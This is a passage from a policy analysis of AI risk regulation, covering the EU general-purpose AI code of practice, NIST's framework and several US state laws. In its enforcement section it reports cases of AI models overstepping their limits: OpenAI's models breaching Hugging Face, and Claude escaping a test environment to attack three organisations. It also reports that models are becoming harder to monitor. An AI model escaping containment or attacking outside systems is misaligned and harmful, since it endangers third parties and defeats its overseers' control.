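The code sets its firmest deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models, although a jury in an American lawsuit could still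 infer wrongdoing from the report.

### One risk, from the first test to the report

Samwald and colleagues set out four risks that a developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The developer also draws up its own list of other risks from five broad types and decides which of them are systemic.

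The developer then writes scenarios, such as a laboratory technician using the model to fill a gap in a published protocol, and decides how many to write and in how much detail.

Under the code, testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, which may mean retraining it or giving it extra tools. In 2023 the British government advised giving evaluators "sufficient time". The EU code is more specific, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. It also lists qualifications that would be enough for a tester, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

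Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer could search, for example, through a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After testing, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a probability and a sum in euros, or as a rating such as "moderate".

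The acceptance decision is based on tiers, which are levels of ability that the developer defines in advance. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. It chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, and must justify both.

A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a certain laboratory step unaided and 18% can with a model's help. Two developers each have such a model and add a safety margin of five percentage points, giving 23%. The first requires further safeguards before release if the figure reaches 20%, so it cannot release the model as it is. The second has set its limit at 30%, so it can. Both have measurable tiers, a tier the model has not reached and a safety margin. The AI Office could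 reject the second developer's reasons, but the code contains no figure that would prove them wrong.

A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. The code lists examples of protections, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The developer decides which to use.

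The last step is the Model Report. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it reached the decision. It also describes every relevant test and attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the developer must normally update the report every six months.

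This procedure does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. A developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before release and share it with the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so the AI Office should know the second developer's limit beforehand. But it may not learn how the model scored against that limit until the day of its public release.

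*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines the biological example in detail. It concludes that developers keep considerable discretion and that their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. It also finds that developers pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can change how much biological risk a model poses. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the code more broadly for requiring tiers and thresholds without enough practical guidance on turning them into a working system.

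In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that deciding when to stop testing, or what counts as a conclusive result, is a judgment about safety, but developers do not have to disclose it as one. She wants a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Model Report meets part of her objection because the developer has to justify its decision to the regulator, but the public may see only a summary.

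### What "state of the art" means

The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever developers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. A developer that only does what its peers consider best therefore falls short of the state of the art.

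The EU code sometimes requires developers to adopt cutting-edge research, which makes it more demanding than American negligence law, under which Choi's reasonable developer need not do so.

Samwald and colleagues require developers to use at least the state of the art when testing models, modelling and estimating risk, and checking whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The requirements are therefore stricter for measuring danger than for preventing it. A general principle narrows this difference by saying that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, but the word "often" leaves developers considerable room to dispute when the principle applies.

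The code does not list the methods that currently qualify. A fixed list would soon go out of date, but without one, developers may not know when the standard has changed. If one company publishes a much better way of bringing out a model's hidden abilities, its rivals' tests could fall short of the code within weeks. If the company keeps the method secret, it is unclear whether the forefront of research has advanced. Developers must record why they chose a particular practice, so the AI Office can examine their reasons later.

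### Other methods and equally safe models

A developer can follow the code and still depart from some of its measures. As a general principle, a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should count as an advance in the state of the art. The rule for security is more definite. The appendix pairs each security objective with a measure. For example, to prevent unauthorised copying of weights, it lists alerts whenever someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, and explains the change in the Model Report. A British approved code of practice gives companies similar freedom.

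The code also allows a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of anything else about it that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If the model meets these conditions, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

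The rule's weak point is what it accepts as a reference model. A model qualifies if it has been through the full assessment. It also qualifies if it was on the market before the code came out, provided the developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So a model from early 2025 that no outsider ever tested could justify skipping outside tests on its successor. But a company can't use the rule for a much more capable new model, which is the kind that causes most concern.

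### Who chose the practices

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They describe nine months of drafting in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Nine of them, from three working groups, led the safety chapter. More than a thousand participants could comment on successive drafts. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters gathered feedback through a survey, working-group meetings and workshops for developers, and made substantial changes in response.

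Consultation of this kind is a good way to find out what informed people will accept, but it doesn't measure whether a practice prevents harm. For many of these practices, nobody had such measurements.

One of the main disputes was over which risks to include. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to other harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. The compromise named fundamental rights among the five broad types of risk, but kept the fixed list of risks that every signatory must assess mostly to the traditional concerns of AI safety. Every signatory must therefore assess the risk of biological weapons, but it assesses discrimination as a systemic risk only if its own analysis identifies it as one.

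Critics also say that the companies shaped the text. OpenAI wrote in a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it had taken part in drafting the code. Developers had their own workshops, and what counts as best practice depends on what they accept. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it now enforces, because compliance and even the meaning of "frontier" still depend partly on developers' own criteria.

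The counterargument is that independent experts wrote the code, civil society groups also took part, and the drafters could hardly have described current practice without asking the companies. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Industry respondents objected to giving outside evaluators generous time, computing power and access, but the final text still calls for "adequate" amounts of all three. The drafters also asked for more management of risk than many developers had promised on their own, including an executive in charge of monitoring risk, which many of the frameworks scored by SaferAI had lacked.

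The charge that lobbying weakened the code is more convincing about the levels of acceptable risk than about the required practices. Developers have to do many things they might have preferred to avoid, but they still decide how much risk is acceptable. Lobbying could explain that, but so could the fact that no one else knew where to set the limit either.

### What signing earns

A developer can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this code is adequate for the purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories who follow the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments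 made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The code states at the outset that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office can find that a company broke the law even if it followed the code in full.

Scholars disagree about whether following the code gives developers a presumption of conformity. It seems not to, because Article 55 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and merely lets developers "rely on" codes. Both *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless credit the code with a presumption, and the drafters' disclaimer does not rule one out, since a presumption can be rebutted. If there were a presumption, the Commission would have to show that a developer following the code had fallen short, whereas without one the developer has to make its own case, using the code as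 its main argument. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission would find it awkward to fault a company for properly following a document it had endorsed.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. GovAI notes that the code still informs how the Commission assesses those means. Refusing to sign therefore gives a developer more freedom in its methods but probably doesn't lower the level of care required.

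### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. The other 13 are ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Many of these 13 are too small for the safety chapter to apply to them, since it covers only models with systemic risk.

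xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list, though absence alone does not show that a company refused.

Mistral AI, which signed the code, was among the companies that had not published the framework they promised at Seoul. As a signatory, it must now give the AI Office an unredacted framework if it has a model with systemic risk. The public might still not see one, because signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

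### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found supervision "very cooperative" until then. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, which may be why some accounts give the later date. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more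 than thirty recipients.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with each of its chapters.

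The AI Office soon had two more concrete incidents to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

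In early October, reports such as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) made public the Commission's questions to the two companies about the incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

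According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a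 failure of risk assessment during internal research.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so they would find it harder than a non-signatory to argue that nobody expected them to control a model during testing. The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, and its security appendix calls for developers to run models in sealed environments, called sandboxes, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. But the Commission can fine the two companies only for breaking the Act, so their promises under the code may not matter if the research exemption applies.

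The procedure for fines is also unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit, with a maximum of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

The AI Office still relies heavily on developers' reports about themselves, whatever happens to these two cases. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Either measure would help with false reports, but would do little about a developer that reports honestly and sets its threshold too high.

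### Guidance on the guidance

The code was written to clarify a law, but it has needed clarification too. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, runs *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website with the full text, two sets of answers to common questions, and an explainer written by the chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent.

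The most detailed example concerns Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which separates four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it under the code |
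| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Watching over the whole process | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

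Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the activities that create it, such as research or product development. When a release date is approaching, the head of product owns the risk but also wants to ship. If the same person monitored the risk, nobody senior would have the job of objecting. A large developer that meets this condition and the corresponding ones for the other three roles, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Smaller companies have simpler conditions.

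The report interprets the measure as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist. Such a checklist item is useful if a company can answer it with a name. To take an invented example, a developer could answer "Does anyone who monitors systemic risk also report on product launches?" in an afternoon.

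The commitment, the measure and the checklist form three layers below the statute's few lines. Each is easier to follow than the one above it but has less legal authority. The drafters could be this specific about job descriptions because banks and other industries have assigned risk responsibilities for decades. Nobody has comparable experience judging how much biological ability a model can safely have, so a checklist for Commitment 4 would be much harder to write.

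### Whether developers changed what they do

There is some evidence that at least one signatory, OpenAI, adjusted its practice. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security, transparency and provenance "in line with the EU framework". Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

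These accounts point to somewhat different conclusions, because a company that has strengthened its approach has changed something, while one that explains how its practices align with the code may only have described existing work in the regulator's terms. Both can be true of different practices. But OpenAI was reporting on itself just before it became liable to fines, so its statements are weak evidence that the code caused any change.

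The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but new American laws, customers' demands and the incidents of summer 2026 all pushed developers in the same direction. Comparing signatories with other companies would remove some of these influences. Suppose the share of signatories using outside biology testers rose from 40% to 80% over two years, while the share among non-signatories rose from 40% to 60%. The extra 20 percentage points might be the effect of signing, or they might reflect the kind of company that signs. The comparison could also understate the code's effect, because the Commission uses the code when it assesses non-signatories too.

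xAI offers a cleaner comparison, though only a single one. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, so if its safety practices moved closer to the code while its copyright practices did not, a general change of attitude at the company would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also compare requirements within the code. If companies that used to give testers two weeks began giving them exactly 20 business days, the code would be the obvious explanation, since there is little reason for several companies to arrive at that number independently.

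The AI Office may already hold the best evidence. Whenever a signatory updates its framework or a Model Report, it must attach a changelog explaining how and why. Companies may give flattering reasons, but investigators can check them against the dates of internal decisions, which signatories must also record. The AI Office could publish an anonymous count of the changes companies attributed to the code, to an incident or to a new test result, without revealing anything about a particular model.

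## The NIST framework and state laws that reward following it

The United States has no equivalent of the EU code, but its AI Risk Management Framework is older and applies to far more companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets standards but does not regulate companies, released the voluntary framework on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) offers it to "organizations of all sizes and in all sectors", so a frontier developer and a hospital that buys a chatbot can use the same text.

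Developers' lawyers pay attention to the framework partly because some state laws make following it or a similar one part of a legal defence.

### From a subcategory to a file of evidence

The framework has four functions. Under "govern", a company assigns responsibility for AI risk and sets its policies. Under "map", it works out what a particular system could do wrong and to whom. It then tests and tracks those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"). NIST divides the functions into categories and subcategories, and *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories.

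Each subcategory describes a result in a sentence or two, and NIST's online Playbook suggests ways to achieve it. Under the first "measure" subcategory, for example, a company chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure* lists twelve suggested actions for this subcategory alone.

Suppose a company sells landlords a chatbot that answers enquiries about flats. It has worked out that the chatbot might invent lease terms, leak applicants' details, or treat people differently according to where they seem to come from. For the last of these risks, it could take six of the twelve actions and file the following (the company and its figures are invented):

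| NIST's suggestion | What the company files |
| --- | --- |
| Choose a test of trustworthiness | A set of 1,000 pairs of enquiries, identical except for the applicant's name |
| Define acceptable limits and a way to correct course | A rule that the answers about availability may differ in at most 1% of pairs, and that the company withdraws the chatbot above that |
| Record how it chose the measure, and which ones it rejected | A note that complaints are a poor measure, because applicants rarely learn what others were told |
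| Record which risks it will not measure, and why | A note that it does not test for emotional dependence, because few conversations last more than five messages |
| Compare results before and after release | 0.6% before release and 0.8% in the first month |
| Check that lines of responsibility are clear | The name of the manager who approves each new version |

This file could be very useful to an auditor, but the company chose the 1% limit itself. A competitor could set its limit at 10%, measure 8%, and file equally complete paperwork for a much worse chatbot.

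The rest of the framework does not set the number either. Another subcategory, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.6* reproduces, calls for a system's remaining risk to stay within "the risk tolerance". Where no regulator or professional body has set a tolerance, NIST leaves companies to develop their own plans for responding to risk. It also invites them to borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggested actions as suit them.

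### What the generative AI profile adds

A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. The profile for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024 and has about 35 pages of suggested actions. They address twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
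- confidently stated falsehoods
- violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- bias
- unhealthy reliance on AI systems
- disinformation
- cyberattacks
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive images
- components from suppliers that nobody can trace

This list includes all three risks that the landlords' chatbot company mapped, but it covers less of what a frontier developer would need. NIST considered only risks for which there was already evidence in 2024, and set aside speculative ones from more advanced systems. The twelve risks don't include loss of control over a model, which every signatory of the EU code must assess. NIST also cited research on biological weapons in which the models of the time gave little help beyond what a search engine offered.

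The suggested actions also focus more on governance, testing before release, disclosing incidents, and tracing where content came from. NIST had limited its public working group to these four subjects.

### How NIST chose the contents, and what is changing

NIST gathered material for the framework through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Anyone could take part. For instance, *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), by UC Berkeley researchers, came out four months before the final version. NIST also publishes crosswalks that match the framework's items with those in other standards, so a company that follows one of those standards can see how much of the framework it already covers.

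As with the EU code, consultation could not show whether the practices work. Choi (2025) points out in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that NIST left that question to its own "future" activities.

NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It will revise the Playbook once the framework is finished. In April 2026 the agency also released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

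The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up under President Biden, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the National Law Review, industry leads the center's work on standards for AI agents, which aims to produce voluntary guidelines. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the framework under its old name.

### Colorado's defence, which nobody used

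Colorado's legislators were the first to write the framework into an AI law. Their 2024 act required developers of "high-risk" AI systems and deployers (the businesses that use them) to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation), or another recognised framework.

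Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that complying with the same documents also supported an affirmative defence against the state's attorney general, which was open to developers, deployers and "other persons". An affirmative defence lets a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is true, but the defendant normally has to prove the defence.

The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it as unconstitutional, and a federal court paused enforcement in April 2026, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

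Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It imposes no general duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). It instead requires companies to meet transparency and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A state working group had already dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revisions. Without the duty of care, companies also had less need for a defence against breaching it.

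### What the Texas act protects

Texas's governor signed the state's act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* shares an eleven-word phrase with Colorado's act, but the two laws are very different.

| | Colorado, 2024 | Texas, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
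| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Do not build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other bans |
| NIST document | The AI Risk Management Framework | The "most recent version" of the generative AI profile |
| Alternatives | ISO 42001 or any other "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems" | Another framework, described in the same eleven words |
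| Is following one compulsory? | For deployers | No |
| Who enforces the act | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | In force |

Lawyers often describe the Texas defence as broader than it is. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as enough, and Fryc gives a similar account. Under the act's wording, however, the defendant must have discovered the violation in one of four ways: through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review process. The NIST condition applies only to internal review. On this reading, following the profile, even perfectly, doesn't protect a company that never discovers its violation, and a company that discovers it by red-teaming doesn't need to follow any framework. The drafting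 is awkward enough that a court might still accept the broader version.

Suppose an employee at the chatbot company adds a hidden instruction for one landlord, telling the chatbot to say that nothing is available whenever an applicant seems to have been born abroad. This is intentional discrimination, which the act prohibits. The monthly tests miss the instruction because they don't use that landlord's settings. After 70 days, a quarterly review of the chatbot's instructions finds it. By then the company has taken 80 of the 100 actions it considers relevant in the profile.

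It may never need the defence. The attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the problem within that time, documents the repair and changes its policies, the attorney general can't sue. But a court might treat this violation as incurable, since the people the chatbot turned away have probably rented elsewhere. The company would then have to prove several things:

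- It discovered the violation itself. A dated review record would be good evidence, especially if it predates the attorney general's notice.
- It did so through an internal review process. A regular review with a named reviewer should qualify, while an engineer who came across the instruction by chance might not.
- It substantially complied with the profile. The company would argue that NIST only suggests the actions, so leaving out 20 of them is no failure. The attorney general could reply that the missing 20 include the ones on disclosing incidents. The act sets no minimum share, and a court would have to decide which actions matter most.
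- It followed the most recent version. If NIST had replaced the profile a month earlier, the company might have to meet the new text at once, because the act gives no time to adapt.

The last condition also gives federal officials some control over a Texas defence. If NIST applied the cuts ordered for the main framework to the profile as well, the profile could lose its material on disinformation and environmental damage, and perhaps some of its material on bias. The chatbot company might then be able to do less about bias and still keep its protection.

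If the defence failed, the penalty for an incurable violation would be between $80,000 and $200,000. The act also allows $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues, or $140,000 to $2.8 million over 70 days.

These sums are small for a frontier developer, which has more to fear from injury lawsuits. The Texas defence does not cover those suits, because it applies only when the attorney general sues under the act. Most of the act's bans also require intent, whereas negligence law covers carelessness, so the defence offers very little protection to a developer that accidentally releases a dangerous model.

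In a negligence suit, the framework is evidence for a jury to weigh. Fryc argues that courts are already using frameworks such as NIST's to define the standard of care in AI cases. But the two decisions Fryc quotes date from 2000 and 2012, so they show only that judges admit voluntary standards as evidence in general. Fryc also cites rulings on punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish a defendant, in which following industry standards didn't protect the company. In one, the manufacturer had known of a remaining danger and failed to warn about it.

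Fryc, writing before Colorado's repeal, describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would go further by protecting developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet on its training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. Under a bill in Washington State, a company that followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001 would be presumed to have complied with the law. California's legislators required developers only to explain how they use such standards.

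### Can a framework without pass marks show that a company did enough?

Choi argues that NIST's risk frameworks can't supply an objective standard of care because they don't call for any particular conduct. In NIST's older cybersecurity framework, for example, companies place themselves in numbered tiers, but two companies in the same tier may have little in common, and the tiers have no established link to the chance of a break-in. Adopting a framework usually means a company has written a justification for what it already does. Choi is nearly as doubtful that failing to follow a framework should count as carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore the frameworks have worse results.

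The usual reply is that the framework has to be flexible to cover every company. A 1% limit may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives inconsistent answers about flats, but absurd for one that gives out instructions for making a pathogen. Flexible guidance also lets companies experiment while a technology is new, and it may attract companies that would refuse anything stricter. Once enough have adopted it, NIST can raise the requirements.

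Choi finds this plausible, but notes that NIST has not used revisions of its cybersecurity framework to add objective measures. He looks to the agency's history for the reason. A 1965 law gave it the job of developing uniform computing standards for the federal government. It published 27 in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties, and 97 more in the second. It could not find a meaningful consensus on software quality. Forcing compliance with federal software standards also led to cost overruns, which helped turn policy against government-written standards. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of them. Choi thinks the agency writes flexible frameworks today largely because experts still do not agree on how to build good software, and that another agency would face the same problem.

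The argument for flexibility is convincing when the framework serves as advice, but much weaker when following it earns immunity, because nearly any company can satisfy it, including careless ones. Immunity on those terms would leave developers with no financial reason to take care, like the overly lax safe harbour in the opening example.

Legislators who want a safe harbour could address the missing limit by requiring companies to register their own limits before release and letting a regulator reject any that are too lax. The chatbot company, for example, could register its 1%. Companies could still choose their methods, as they can under the framework, but someone in government would have to judge the numbers, which NIST has avoided doing.

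### Ohio's safe harbour for cybersecurity

Supporters of NIST-based defences often point to a 2018 Ohio law. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives businesses an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The required scope of the programme depends on the business's size, resources and activities, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

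This protection is more useful to a company than the Texas defence, because it works against lawsuits by victims and does not depend on who discovered the problem. It is also clearer, because the law names the frameworks that count. Businesses have a year to adapt when a framework changes. Some of the frameworks, such as the Center for Internet Security's controls, describe fairly specific precautions, although a business can choose NIST's looser cybersecurity framework instead.

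A business must also follow its own programme. If the programme says that staff will repair known weaknesses within 30 days, and a thief gets in through one they had ignored for 90 days, the defence may well fail. A similar condition in an AI law would give developers a reason to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, but also a reason to promise less.

Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* explains that the protection does not cover claims for breach of contract or under other statutes, and that it is available only under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts. A company with customers across the country still has to consider its liability in other states.

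After eight years, there is little evidence of how well the law works. No prominent ruling has settled what "reasonably conforms" means, and the law's effect on security is unclear. Choi quotes the cybersecurity lawyer Melanie Teplinsky's view that voluntary compliance with NIST's cybersecurity framework has "largely failed to generate effective cybersecurity", but this is about the framework in general, not Ohio. Researchers could compare breaches at Ohio businesses with those in neighbouring states before and after 2018. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because large companies tend to run one security programme for the whole country, and a business that improves its monitoring may report more breaches because it notices more.

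Choi describes an "inverse safe harbor", proposed by Teplinsky and the law professor Derek Bambauer, that would make developers automatically liable if they engaged in practices on a list of the worst ones. An AI version of the list might include releasing a chatbot for landlords without testing whether it treats groups of applicants differently. But a developer that avoided everything on the list still wouldn't know whether it had done enough.

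## California's law requiring developers to explain which standards they use

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside standards. Each company chooses its own standards, and California offers no reward for following them. But the state can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework.

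### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (including affiliates' revenue), have to publish a framework. A smaller company that trains such a model must still report serious incidents and publish a short description of each model it releases.

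The framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. NIST's list of risks is much broader. SB 53's definition doesn't cover a chatbot that turns away thousands of tenants because of their names, or one that cuts a company's market value by $1 billion, since the act excludes lost equity value.

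A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the security of its model weights. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not define these terms or name any documents. NIST's framework is an obvious candidate for a national standard, and ISO 42001 for an international one. It is harder to tell what counts as an "industry-consensus" best practice, because the act does not specify how many companies have to agree.

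A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. On a literal reading, a company could meet this part of the duty by writing that it had looked at NIST's framework and decided not to use it.

The company must comply with whatever framework it publishes, so in Kaplow's terms it writes a rule for itself and the state enforces it. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If a large developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity.

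### Trust, but verify

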